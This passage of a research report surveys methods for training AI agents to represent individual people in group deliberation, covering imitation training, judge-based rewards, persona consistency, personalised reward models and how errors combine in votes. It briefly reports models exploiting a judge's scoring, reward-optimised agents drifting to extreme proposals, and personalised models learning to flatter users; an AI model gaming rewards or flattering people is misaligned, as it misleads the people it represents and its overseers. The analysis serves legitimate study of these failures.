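The loss also counts every token equally, regardless of how much it matters to the decision. If a model predicts ordinary phrasing slightly better, by 0.05 per token, the total loss over a 40-token reply falls by 2. The loss falls by only 0.69 when the model goes from complete uncertainty to certainty about whether a participant will write "should" or "should not". A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned what people think. A better check is to recompute the loss with the personas shuffled among the participants, as in the earlier test.

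### The consensus experiment

Jarrett and colleagues used imitation training for the consensus process described earlier, in which people criticise a mediator's draft before it writes a revised statement. People discussed divisive political issues in the United Kingdom. Researchers wrote 175 questions by hand, used them to prompt a language model for 10,000 more, and removed the offensive, nonsensical and uncontentious ones, which left 5,645. An average session took an hour and covered three questions.

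The data contain 1,662 episodes with 2,290 participants. Jarrett and colleagues trained on 1,332 episodes with 1,828 participants and tested on the other 330 episodes with the remaining 462. No person or question appeared in both sets, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising either.

The representatives replaced people only at the critique step. Each one received the question, the draft, the opinion the participant had just written on that question, and the participant's opinions and critiques from the other two discussions. Since it already had the participant's opinion, it only had to predict how they would react to the draft, which is much easier than predicting the opinion itself.

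Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned 1-billion-weight and 30-billion-weight versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. They stopped training when predictions for the held-out participants were best, which was after 150 steps for the small model and 10 for the large one. At 128 critiques per step, the large model was trained on at most 1,280 critiques, less than a quarter of the training set. From so few examples, a model is more likely to learn what a critique looks like and how to use the notes in the prompt than to learn subtle differences between individuals.

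Both fine-tuned models assigned a higher probability to the held-out participants' real critiques than the original models did. Jarrett and colleagues also had an *autorater*, a large version of the language model PaLM 2, choose between each representative's critique and the person's own. Fine-tuning and larger size both improved the representatives' results, and in further comparisons the fine-tuned 30B model came close to the real critiques.

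Some of this improvement depended on information about the person. In a test of small models trained with different personas, the participant's opinions and critiques on other questions improved predictions most. Adding demographics to these made almost no difference, and demographics alone did much worse. But the participant's earlier critiques show how she writes as well as what she thinks, and predicting either raises a model's likelihood score.

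Jarrett and colleagues print samples for one participant that illustrate the difference between average and individual speech. The participant accepted a mandatory wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people out of the country. The fine-tuned 1B model generated a reply that almost anybody might have written, which only expressed agreement with the draft and said that it "captures the nuances of the issue well". The fine-tuned 30B model's reply also expressed agreement but included a warning against a tax so severe that people would leave. One example proves little, but the first reply would score quite well for style despite omitting the only point the participant wanted to make.

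### Replacing one person or the whole group

Jarrett and colleagues then replaced either one randomly chosen participant or everyone in the group with representatives. They ran the mediator on the resulting critiques and compared its revised statement with the one it had written from the real critiques. A separate model estimated how much each replaced participant would agree with each statement, and these estimates served as the payoffs.

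When one person was replaced, the autorater's scores differed little between representatives. Even the worst, the 1B model without fine-tuning, was only 13% below the ceiling. When everyone was replaced, that gap grew to 30%, and the fine-tuned 30B model did notably better than the others. The payoff measure was more sensitive. Representatives without fine-tuning significantly lowered estimated payoffs in both tests, while fine-tuned ones lowered them little or not at all.

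The autorater's results with one replacement probably reflect the mediator more than the representatives, because Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator disregards outlying critiques. Suppose four of five parents ask it to mention the cost of the lockers, and Carla asks for a counsellor. If the mediator ignores her request, her representative could write "I agree", or nonsense, and the statement would stay the same. If the representative of Ben, who is in the majority, writes nonsense, the mediator discards it and follows the other three parents who mentioned the cost. But if all five representatives write nonsense, the mediator has no sensible critiques to follow.

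*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a design that could produce this behaviour. The Habermas Machine, the system behind the mediator in the experiment, generates multiple candidate statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how much each member would agree with each candidate, and a simulated election picks the winner. A statement that accommodates one unusual critic at the expense of four others would rarely win. This is only a possible explanation, since Jarrett and colleagues treated the mediator as a black box.

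A good result when a representative replaces one person is therefore ambiguous. The representative may have written what the person would have written, or the person may never have had any influence. The designer of a mediator needs to know which explanation is correct, particularly if the people without influence are usually the ones with unusual views.

### How far the result goes

The experiment shows that training on some people's critiques can help a model write critiques for others. It is weaker evidence of how a current system would do. Chinchilla and PaLM 2 are old by today's standards, and the baselines were the same models before fine-tuning, which had only the prompt to indicate what a critique was. A modern assistant might do as well without training on critiques, or it might write more politely than any participant. Nobody seems to have published a replication in the almost three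 years since.

The payoffs are another weak point, because they came from a 1B model developed alongside the mediator and none of the participants read the new statements. If this model tends to predict agreement with any reasonable compromise, its payoffs won't reflect the loss when Carla's one objection disappears. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human validation would have been better. They also note that they trained for likelihood rather than outcome equivalence, the goal they had defined, and that the real participants wrote the opinions. A representative that joins a discussion in someone's absence also has to write that person's opinion.

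Their warning against using such agents in place of people follows partly from the training method. A model trained by imitation copies whatever is in the data, including people's biases, and is not rewarded for being truthful or open about its reasons. Ahn and colleagues' finding that two models lost individual signal through fine-tuning is another reason for caution, although those models learned from survey answers rather than from people's responses to one another.

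### Training on what a person could have said

Imitation treats the parent's actual reply as the only correct one, even though she might have made the same point in many other ways. *Reinforcement learning* avoids this. The model produces several attempts, a scorer rates each one, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely, so the result depends on what the scorer rewards.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, compared several possibilities on real people. They used chats between people and AI assistants, and discussions on Reddit, and tested the models on users who had played no part in training. All versions began with imitation training of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One version then learned from a reward for matching the content of the user's real reply, and another from a reward for giving that reply a high probability. In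 the version they propose, a judge model sees the real reply and the model's reply, and gives a score *s* from 1 to 7 for how likely it is that the model's reply came from the user. The reward is

(min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6.

The cap at 5 means the model gains nothing from seeming much more like the user than the user does. Wang and colleagues added it because models had exploited the judge this way in early experiments.

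Human raters then saw a user's history and two replies, and picked the one they thought was real. On the chats, they chose the model's reply over the user's own in 57% of cases after training with this reward, compared with 49% after imitation alone and 50% with the reward for content. On Reddit the figures were 50%, 41% and 52%. A perfect copy would score 50%, so 57% is not obviously better. The model may have learned what raters expect a user to sound like. Consistent with this, the trained model's replies on the chats also scored higher than the users' own on an automated measure of how well replies fitted the conversation and the user's past behaviour.

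This reward has a serious gap for a model that represents someone. A parent who worries about both teenagers' mental health and the state's power over them could plausibly support or oppose the social media ban. A judge who knows only her history may find a reply on either side convincing, although only one matches her vote. The new reward did clearly improve content in Wang and colleagues' study. On a third set of conversations, which the models had not trained on, similarity to the real replies rose from 0.18 with imitation alone to 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's replies were still far from what the users wrote.

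A developer can also train the model that writes the persona and leave the one that speaks unchanged. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a model write a description of a user from a real conversation. A second model used the description to play the user in a new conversation, and a judge compared the two conversations and reported what was missing. With a small model, one round of this feedback raised the similarity score from 3.4 to 4.9 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.1. The researchers then trained the small model to write the improved descriptions directly. Its descriptions led to more faithful simulations than descriptions written by GPT-5.5, a much larger model.

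This approach suits a platform like Habermolt. The parent could still read and correct her notes, and the platform would judge them by what her agent does with them. The scores are inflated, however, because the model was given the conversation that its description was supposed to reproduce. Mehri and colleagues also report gains on tasks the description hadn't covered, which are closer to what a representative has to do.

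### Rewarding an agent for staying in character

Another approach rewards agreement with the persona itself, which requires no record of what the person did. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to stop simulated people from losing their character during a conversation. A model that plays a depressed patient, for example, may seem cured after a few kind words. A judge model gave 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent in three kinds of comparison:

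- *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of the agent's lines that fit its persona.
- *Line-to-line consistency* is the share of its lines that contradict nothing it wrote earlier.
- *Question-and-answer consistency* compares answers to questions about the persona, such as whether the patient likes crowds, with answers that the judge infers from the conversation so far.

The judge agreed with human raters in a little under four fifths of cases. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B fit its persona fairly poorly, with 62% of its lines consistent in open conversation, 66% as a patient and 82% as a student. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained it with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. Consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, more than with imitation training, and stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

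Training a model to keep its persona consistent addresses the worry that an agent speaking for a parent might forget the parent's views during a long debate. But the patients, students and conversation partners in Abdulhai and colleagues' study were all invented, so the personas could not be checked against real people's behaviour. The researchers warn against treating consistent personas as faithful ones, and note that their reward may penalize justified changes of mind.

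In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, Hong (2026) trained one policy to control many characters in a life-simulation game. A language model turns each character's description into an *embedding* (a list of numbers), which the policy uses along with the situation to choose actions. The training includes a loss that falls when a second network can match a character's sequence of actions to the right description. With this loss, matching was up to 17 times better than chance for characters not seen in training. When the loss was removed, the policy earned the same or higher reward in the game, but its behaviour no longer revealed which character it was playing.

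Hong's results illustrate how a policy can do its task well while ignoring its persona, and how a developer can prevent this. But behaviour can identify a character without being right for that character. If the policy always sent shy characters to parties and sociable ones to the library, an observer could still match every character to its description.

Training can also build the persona into the model's weights instead of leaving it in the prompt. In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on descriptions and examples of an "accountable professional", who asks for missing information, admits when a task is impossible, challenges false premises and changes position only for good evidence. They then removed the description and rewarded the model for choosing the right kind of action and for carrying it out well. The trained model beat the original in 10 of 12 tests,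 while a fixed description in the prompt improved results in 6 and worsened them in 6.

When trained only on the rewards, without the first stage, the model learned to answer every time. It scored 99.9% on requests clear enough to answer and 0% on those where it should have asked a question. A representative trained on rewards alone could similarly learn to agree with every draft, if most people usually do. R²A also uses a benchmark that supplies the right action for an ideal professional, whereas the parent's representative should do whatever she would have done, including accepting a false premise when she would have.

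### A consistent agent with the wrong portrait

Suppose the parent's interview was about children's mental health, and her agent noted that she supports the social media ban. If the interviewer had asked about enforcement, she would have said that she opposes any ban that requires children to prove their age with an identity document, as the proposal under discussion does. In twenty contributions, her agent defends the ban, never contradicts itself and correctly answers every question about its notes. It scores 100% on all three kinds of consistency, even though it votes for a proposal she opposes.

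A less consistent agent might have done better by accident. Let *q* be the probability that the notes have her position right on a yes-or-no question, and *c* the probability that the agent follows them. If these are independent, the agent votes as she would with probability

*cq* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*).

If the notes are right 70% of the time, training that raises consistency from 66% to 90% also raises the share of correct votes from 56% to 66%. If the notes are right only 40% of the time, the same training lowers that share from 47% to 42%. Notes may well be wrong this often on questions where one condition reverses a person's view and the interviewer never asked about that condition.

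Consistency is still worth having because an agent that forgets accurate notes is useless, and the parent can find and correct errors that come from the notes more easily than random ones. But a consistency score doesn't measure *q*, which requires comparing the agent with what she actually does.

### Training for the outcome

The closest example so far of training on a real group outcome is *PEMAND* (Sun, Sameen and colleagues, 2026), which predicts how many trips a household makes and whether it moves home. A language model plays each member of the household, with a persona inferred from survey data. The members make separate proposals and then negotiate, while another model rejects contributions that don't fit a persona or the household's circumstances.

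Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the members on proposals that a judge had approved. They then ran several negotiations for each household in the training data, kept the best one, and trained the model to imitate it. They scored each negotiation as

−*a* × |predicted decision − real decision| + *b* × judge's average rating,

where *a* and *b* set how much each part counts. On a travel survey from the Seattle area, the average error was 3.70 trips for the first proposals without fine-tuning and 3.10 with it. Negotiation reduced it to 3.05, the model that rejects contributions to 2.59, and the training on selected negotiations to 1.99. The best conventional statistical method had an error of 2.75.

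Including the real decision in the reward clearly helped. But the accuracy part of the reward depends only on the household's total, so it stays the same if the model swaps the mother's trips with her teenage son's. The judge also rates whether contributions fit the personas, so it may penalize the swap, but probably not if both versions look plausible. Training could then reinforce the same error as when Ben's and Carla's representatives traded places.

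Training for outcome equivalence would have to compare payoffs for each person. For the consensus experiment, a developer could replace one participant's critique with each of several written by her representative, run the mediator on each, and estimate how much she would agree with the resulting statements. The reward would increase as this estimate approached her estimated agreement with the statement based on her real critique. To meet the definition, the developer would have to repeat this with many mediators and reduce the largest difference, or at least the average one.

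The amount of computation seems manageable. With four attempts at each of the 5,484 training critiques and ten mediators per attempt, one pass through the data takes about 220,000 mediator runs. Human data are the greater difficulty, because existing records contain no critiques of the drafts that other mediators would have written. The developer can therefore vary only the last step, in which a mediator turns critiques of the old draft into a revised statement.

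Each person's payoff is also unknown. A model that could reliably predict the parent's agreement with any statement would already contain most of the information her representative needs, and learning this from a few answers is hard. If the payoff model is wrong, training will exploit its mistakes. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports a case of this with a different scorer, a model trained to tell simulated users from real ones. When its developers trained the scorer only once and then optimised the simulator against it, the simulated users became easier to tell from real people. A payoff model that predicts roughly average agreement for everyone would be worse in one respect, because nobody would notice when it wrongly rated an average representative as equivalent to Carla.

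A mediator that ignores unusual critiques can also undermine training. If nothing Carla writes can change the statement, every attempt by her representative earns the same reward, and the representative learns nothing about her. It might then represent her badly under a mediator that responds to such critiques. When a whole group of representatives is trained together, one's error can compensate for another's. Replacing only one real participant at a time with a representative prevents this, but it also gives the mediator more opportunity to discard the representative's mistakes.

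Adding an outcome reward to imitation training would probably be safer than replacing imitation with it. Imitation would keep the representative close to what the person wrote when the mediator ignores her, and the outcome reward would give more weight to the few words that change the decision. The developer should then test the result with mediators not used in training and ask the participants to rate the statements.

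## Learning a person's preferences from limited data

Imitation training teaches a model what the parent would write. A developer can instead infer the parent's preferences from her past choices and have the model act on them. Choosing between two statements takes her less time than writing one, and an inferred preference can apply to drafts unlike anything she has written. But nobody can observe a preference directly, so the inference may be wrong in ways that her past choices don't reveal.

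### Rewards and choices

A *reward model* gives each response a number, *r*, which is higher for responses that people like more. People are bad at assigning such numbers consistently, so researchers usually show them two responses and ask which is better. The *Bradley–Terry formula* links the choice to the numbers:

P(person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

The probability is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if the difference is 1, and 95% if it is 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

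Developers typically train one reward model for everyone. Suppose that Ana and Ben each choose a statement in favour of lockers over one in favour of a counsellor 90% of the time, and Carla does so 10% of the time. Reward models fitted to each person separately would score the locker statement 2.2 points higher than the counsellor statement for Ana and Ben, and 2.2 points lower for Carla. A shared model trained on equal numbers of their choices can only fit the average rate of 63%, which puts the locker statement 0.55 points higher for all three. This understates Ana and Ben's preference and reverses Carla's. A language model that maximises this shared reward will support the lockers every time, so its output will not reflect Carla's view at all.

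In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) show that a compromise between users' preferences can be worse than siding with the majority. In one simulation, users wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze. The robot trained on a shared reward went somewhere none of them wanted.

### Four ways to model one person

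Poddar and colleagues give each user a *latent code*, a learned user code of the kind described at the start of this report. Their method works as follows:

1. An encoder network reads a few of the user's choices and produces a probability distribution over possible codes.
2. The program draws a code *z* from it and passes *z* to the reward model with each response, so the reward becomes *r*(response, *z*).
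3. Training changes both networks to make the user's other choices more probable. A penalty keeps the codes close to a common starting distribution unless the choices justify moving away.
4. For a new user, the encoder reads her choices and produces a code without further training.

The researchers tested this on invented users. In the first test, one user always chose the more helpful of two responses and the other always chose the more honest one. The researchers kept only the pairs on which the two disagreed, so a shared reward model could hardly do better than chance. It predicted 49.8% of choices, while the latent code predicted 74.8%. With four such users, the figures were 53.5% for the shared model and 61.5% for the latent code.

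A second design learns a small set of reward functions that everybody shares and gives each person her own mixture of them:

*r*ᵢ(response) = *w*ᵢ₁φ₁(response) + *w*ᵢ₂φ₂(response) + …

Here the φ's are the shared functions and the *w*'s are person *i*'s weights. One function might reward detail and another caution. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the functions and weights together from many users, then freezes the functions and fits only the weights for a new user. It was tested on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and rated the replies. With only about four examples per user, its reported accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for a shared model.

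That result has not held up. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released code stored each chosen reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen reply by punctuation alone. When they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that the method started from. They report that the original researchers attribute the difference between the published figures and theirs to this bug.

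A third option is to train an *adapter* for each person, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for ten of 50 famous people, using 100 pairs of responses per person. Training directly made the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. On questions where the people disagreed, adapters predicted choices much better than prompts did. An adapter trained on one person gave no such benefit for another, so every new user would need their own training data. However, the choices were GPT-4's guesses about what the famous people would prefer, rather than choices they had made themselves. Human annotators agreed with the guesses 78% of the time.

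The fourth design, sometimes called *active persona inference*, has a model write a description of a person's likely preferences. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose a reason for each of a user's choices, and keeps the reasons that help predict her other choices. It turns these into a short profile and adds a few of her most informative past choices. The parent could read and correct this profile, unlike a code or an adapter.

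The examples seem to matter more than the written profile, at least for the largest model Ryan and colleagues tried. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, accuracy was 56.7% without information about the user, 53.7% with a profile alone and 62.0% with examples alone. The profiles were also rather generic. When another model compared them with what PRISM participants had said they wanted, it found a strong match for 56% of participants, but also for 46–47% of randomly mismatched pairs.

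### Results on real people

Tests on invented users can show that a method finds large, simple differences between people. Only tests on real people's choices can show whether it finds the differences between real people, and the results of those tests are much weaker. Ryan and colleagues compared several methods on Chatbot Arena and PRISM users. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
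|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, nothing about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Prompted model with profile and examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Latent code | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Mixture of a few typical users | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Shared reward model, fine-tuned | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same with profile and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The shared reward model was given no information about the individual, yet it beat every earlier personalised method. It had the advantage that it could be trained on the full datasets, including data from users with too few choices to personalise for. Adding profiles and examples to it made no reliable difference.

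In a more direct test, Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, fitted both, and then set all the deviations to zero. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point on Community Alignment, a large multi-country dataset of people's preferences between model responses. The result was the same for people who had made more than 200 choices. For new users with five choices each, fitting a deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with treating them as average users.

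The method can find individual preferences if they are strong enough. For invented users with opposing tastes, each user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52%. When the researchers planted an artificial disagreement in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They caution that real preferences may be weaker, or take a form that their method can't represent.

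The best positive result comes from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), which also mixes shared reward functions. Real users preferred responses tailored to them over GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. This comparison can't separate personal tastes from qualities that most people like. Giving each user responses tailored to someone else would have separated the two, as in the shuffling test described earlier.

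Information about the user can make predictions worse. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding a user profile made some reward models more accurate but lowered the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on lifestyle questions from 71.2% to 68.6%.

These studies measure which chatbot replies a person likes, and people may largely agree about that even when they disagree about politics. Someone who opposes a wealth tax can still like a clear and accurate explanation of it. The failures are therefore a reason to doubt personal reward models trained on chatbot ratings, but they are weaker evidence about how well a model could learn the parent's views from choices between policies. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this may also be difficult. Latent codes did well on questions particular to each person but poorly where people disagreed, perhaps because the codes for liking and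 disliking something are too similar.

### How far to trust a few answers

With five noisy choices, treating a newcomer as average can beat learning about her. A short derivation shows when this stops being true. Suppose the parent's stable view is *v*, and people's views vary around a population average *m* with variance *B* (between people). She gives *n* answers, each equal to *v* plus independent noise with variance *N*. Let ȳ be the average of her answers. A sensible estimate is a weighted average,

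λȳ + (1 − λ)*m*.

The weight λ on her own answers introduces noise, and the weight on the population introduces error because she isn't average. Over many people, the expected squared error is

λ²*N*/*n* + (1 − λ)²*B*.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ*N*/*n* = (1 − λ)*B*, and therefore

λ = *n* / (*n* + *N*/*B*).

If the noise variance is four times the variance between people, the average of a person's answers should get a weight of 0.2 after one answer, 0.5 after four and 0.8 after sixteen. For a parent whose support for the social media ban is 85 when the population average is 60, the estimate would average 72.5 after four answers and 80 after sixteen.

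This is the same λ as in the shrinkage formula, but here it describes how a model should behave rather than how models have been found to behave. The pull towards the average is a fault when it is stronger than the evidence warrants or when the model's estimate of the average is wrong. Some designs try to learn the right amount of pull. The reward model in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, gives a user's code more influence when it carries a strong signal and less when it is uncertain.

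The ratio *N*/*B* depends on the kind of answer. For direct survey answers in the Twin-2K-500 data, it was only 0.63, which gives a single answer to the question at issue a weight of 0.61. A choice between two long chatbot replies is much noisier evidence of a view on policy, so a ratio of 4 or more is plausible. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If a person gives sixteen answers in one evening while tired, the same mood affects them all, and the formula would give them too much weight.

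### Answers about other things

The derivation assumes that every answer is about the question to be decided. Usually the agent has answers to other questions, which are far less informative because, as Ahn and colleagues found, most of the stable signal in a person's answers is specific to the question.

The agent can learn only the parent's general tendency from her answers to questions unrelated to the ban, such as choices about holidays and recipes, no matter how many she answers. That tendency is about 10% of the stable signal, whereas a single direct answer about the ban would give the agent about 61%.

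Answers to related questions fall in between. If people's stable views on the ban and on phones at school correlate 0.5, one answer about phones recovers 0.5² × 0.61, or about 15%, of the stable signal about the ban. The ridge regression described earlier, which used people's whole records, recovered about a quarter on average. A good record on neighbouring topics is therefore useful, but its value falls with the square of the correlation, and a topic that seems closely related may correlate too weakly to help much.

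### Choices that fit several preferences

More data reduce noise, but they don't help distinguish between preferences that would have produced the same choices. Statisticians call this a failure of *identifiability*. Suppose the parent has made three choices about her children's school and will next vote on lockers.

| The parent chose | Over | Less screen time? | Cheaper? | Listed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
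| Printed homework | A paid homework app | yes | yes | yes |
| Phones in bags | A tablet for every pupil | yes | yes | yes |
| Phone-free school trips | Lending phones for trips | yes | yes | yes |
| *Next vote:* lockers for £9,000 | Keeping the present rule | yes | no | no |

Her choices could mean that she wants less screen time or that she wants the school to save money, since either reading explains all of them. A reward model that gives 2 points for less screen time assigns the same probabilities to her choices as one that gives 2 points for saving money, but the first predicts that she will vote for the lockers and the second that she will vote against them. She may also have been in a hurry and ticked whatever came first. Thirty more choices of the same kind would raise λ towards 1 and leave the agent confident in a reading that might be wrong.

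Ryan and colleagues describe a common version of this problem. When someone prefers one chatbot reply to another, she may like what it says or how it says it, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. If the parent picks a reply because it is shorter, and that reply happens to support the ban, her agent may record a political view she doesn't hold.

Some ambiguity is harmless for prediction. In the design that mixes shared reward functions, a developer can replace the functions with suitable combinations of them, adjust everybody's weights to match, and get exactly the same predictions, as Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both point out. But it would be a mistake to tell the parent that her weight on "function 3" is how much she cares about privacy.

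The size of a reward is a more serious ambiguity. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences, so rewards of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as 50 and 0. How large the differences look also depends on how carefully someone chooses. If Carla cares a great deal about the counsellor but fills in forms carelessly, her choices could imply the same strength of preference as those of Ben, who cares a little about the lockers but is always careful. Without further assumptions, a platform can't tell from people's choices how strongly they feel.

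### Acting on an inferred preference

Once a model has a reward for the parent, it can either choose as she would, with the probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, or always take the option with the highest reward. If she would vote yes with probability 0.7, an agent that copies her probabilities matches her vote 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while an agent that always votes yes matches it 70% of the time. The second agent predicts her vote more accurately, but it doesn't reflect her ambivalence, and it doesn't behave as she does in the sense of the formal definitions above.

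Optimisation causes more trouble when the agent can write its own proposals. Suppose the parent preferred keeping phones in bags to allowing them at lunch, and lockers to bags. A simple reward model may then assign higher rewards to stricter rules. She has never compared lockers with anything stricter, so the data don't show where her preference for strictness stops. An agent searching for the highest reward might propose excluding any child who brings a phone to school.

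Developers usually limit this by penalising the optimised model for moving away from a starting model. If the starting model writes response *u* with probability π₀(*u*), the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives it a new probability proportional to

π₀(*u*) × e^(*r*(*u*)/β),

where a larger β means a stricter penalty. Let an imitation model of the parent propose bags with probability 0.70, lockers with 0.29 and exclusion with 0.01, and let the learned rewards be 1, 2 and 6. With β = 4, the probability of proposing exclusion rises to only 3%. With β = 1, it rises to 50%. A position that the imitation model considered almost impossible for her has become her agent's most likely proposal, because of a reward that nobody ever checked with her.

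Tang and colleagues suggest a hard limit of this kind on personalisation. They worry mainly about echo chambers and people with extreme views, and Ryan and colleagues add that personalised models may learn to tell users what they most want to hear. This failure would be hard to notice in a representative, because an agent trained on which statements the parent likes could learn to write flattering versions of her views, which she would then approve.

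The reward may also be inaccurate to begin with. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores from trained reward models correlated only weakly with human ratings of personalised responses, at about 0.3, similar to the stronger prompted models. The raters agreed only moderately with each other, and none of them was the user the response was for. The paper argues that this user would ideally be the judge.

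Imitation stays close to what people have said, including their mistakes, whereas a reward model can treat an occasional misread ballot as noise. This helps only when the mistakes are random. If someone always ticks the first option when tired, the reward model will learn that habit as a preference.

An imitator is also limited to the kinds of things people have already said, while an optimiser could find a compromise on lockers that she would like and nobody has thought of. Optimisation is therefore useful for drafting suggestions that she will see before they take effect. When an agent speaks in her absence, it seems safer to use the learned reward only to choose among contributions she could plausibly have made, and to keep the penalty strict.

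### Asking better questions

The agent could not predict the parent's vote on the lockers from her three choices, but one more question would have helped a lot. If the agent had asked whether she would accept a cheaper school day with more screen time, her answer would have favored one of the two main interpretations of her choices. *Active elicitation* means selecting questions by how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty.

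Shenfeld and colleagues use a user's earlier answers to choose the next question. After each answer, their program works out which mixture weights are still plausible for the user, then asks about the pair of responses for which those weights give the most conflicting predictions. They estimate that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a user's weights. Poddar and colleagues chose questions by how much the answers should reveal about the latent code, and achieved the same performance with half as many questions. They tested this on simulated robots and simulated users. Their language experiments tested only the accuracy of the reward model, as *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) notes.

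A program can only resolve uncertainty that it represents. If none of the shared reward functions involves identity documents, no sequence of pairs will reveal the parent's objection to a ban that requires such documents. The program may still assign near certainty to its estimate of her preferences. An interviewer could discover the objection with one question: "Is there any version of this ban you would oppose?" A sensible procedure would start with a short open interview about the topic of the vote, then use well-chosen comparisons to settle what remains unclear.

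All of this takes the parent's time. A ten-minute interview before every discussion might be acceptable when the topic is a ban that affects her children, but excessive when it is the colour of the school fence. The agent could ask only when its prediction of her view is uncertain and a different answer might change the result. It would not ask if it estimated a 95% chance that she supported a proposal, or if the proposal was going to pass by a wide margin. But its probability estimates would then have to be reliable, and it would rarely consult a person whose view rarely changes the result.

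The most revealing questions are often the ones people least want to answer. To learn why the parent opposes identity checks, an agent may have to ask about her immigration status or a past experience with the police. If she suspects that others can see her answers, she may refuse or give a safer version. Some people may also slant their answers to influence the vote. Learned codes and adapters don't avoid the privacy problem, since they store information about her too.

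Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, partly reduce the loss of privacy by letting the people who supply the background data stay anonymous. Their method learns the main ways people's preferences differ by analyzing a pool of choices with no record of who made which. They have tested it only on simulated control tasks. A new user, such as the parent, still has to answer questions about herself, so she can't be anonymous to her own representative.

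## How individual errors combine in a group decision

A group of representatives can be wrong about many of the people it represents and still reach the decision they would have reached, or be wrong about only a few and reach the opposite decision. The result depends on the direction of the errors and on the rule that combines the representatives' contributions.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

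Suppose a share *p* of the electorate supports the social media ban, and each representative votes as its person would with probability *a*, whichever side she is on. The yes votes come from supporters whom the model reads correctly and opponents whom it misreads, so their expected share is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) = ½ + (2*a* − 1)(*p* − ½).

The errors therefore multiply the majority's lead by 2*a* − 1. At 85% accuracy this factor is 0.7, so a 52% majority shrinks to 51.4%. The model switches the votes of 7.8% of the electorate from yes to no and 7.2% from no to yes, and these errors nearly cancel.

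The ban still wins if the electorate is large. With 100 voters and independent errors, the representatives produce a yes majority only about 60% of the time. This rises to 88% with 1,000 voters and above 99.9% with 10,000.

Now suppose that the model misclassifies 10% of the ban's supporters as opponents and makes no other mistakes. It is wrong about only 5.2% of the electorate, so it is 94.8% accurate, but support drops from 52% to 46.8% and the ban fails. Misclassifying a little over 2% of the electorate in this way is enough to reverse the result, so even a model with almost 98% accuracy could get it wrong.

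A developer should therefore report error rates for supporters and opponents separately. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) reports errors of 10 points or more in some groups' vote shares, even with individual accuracy near 85%.

Symmetric errors can also do harm, because they pull every result towards 50%. If the ban needs two thirds of the votes and 70% of people support it, a vote by representatives with 85% accuracy will show 64% support, and the ban will fail. If only 10% of people support it, the vote will show 22%, and more than half of those yes votes will come from representatives of people who oppose the ban. This doesn't change the result of a majority vote, but an association that divided its money in proportion to votes would give the minority's option 22% of the money instead of 10%.

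### When every representative leans towards the same prior

Shrinkage, the pull towards what a model expects of people in general, produces errors in one direction even when it affects everyone equally. Suppose 100 parents have views on the ban between 0 and 1, and each votes yes if her view is above 0.5. Sixty of them hold the view 0.4 and forty hold 0.8. The model's prior is 0.6, and λ, the weight on the person's own view, is 0.4. The representatives then express

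- 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 for each of the sixty opponents, and
- 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68 for each of the forty supporters.

All 100 representatives vote yes, although 60 of the parents would have voted no. The table shows the results for the same parents under several rules. The two budget rules use the school association's £9,000.

| Result | From the parents | From their representatives |
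|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 40% | 100% |
| Median view | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Average view | 0.56 | 0.584 |
| Money for the proposal, split by votes | £3,600 | £9,000 |
| Money for the proposal, split by average view | £5,040 | £5,256 |

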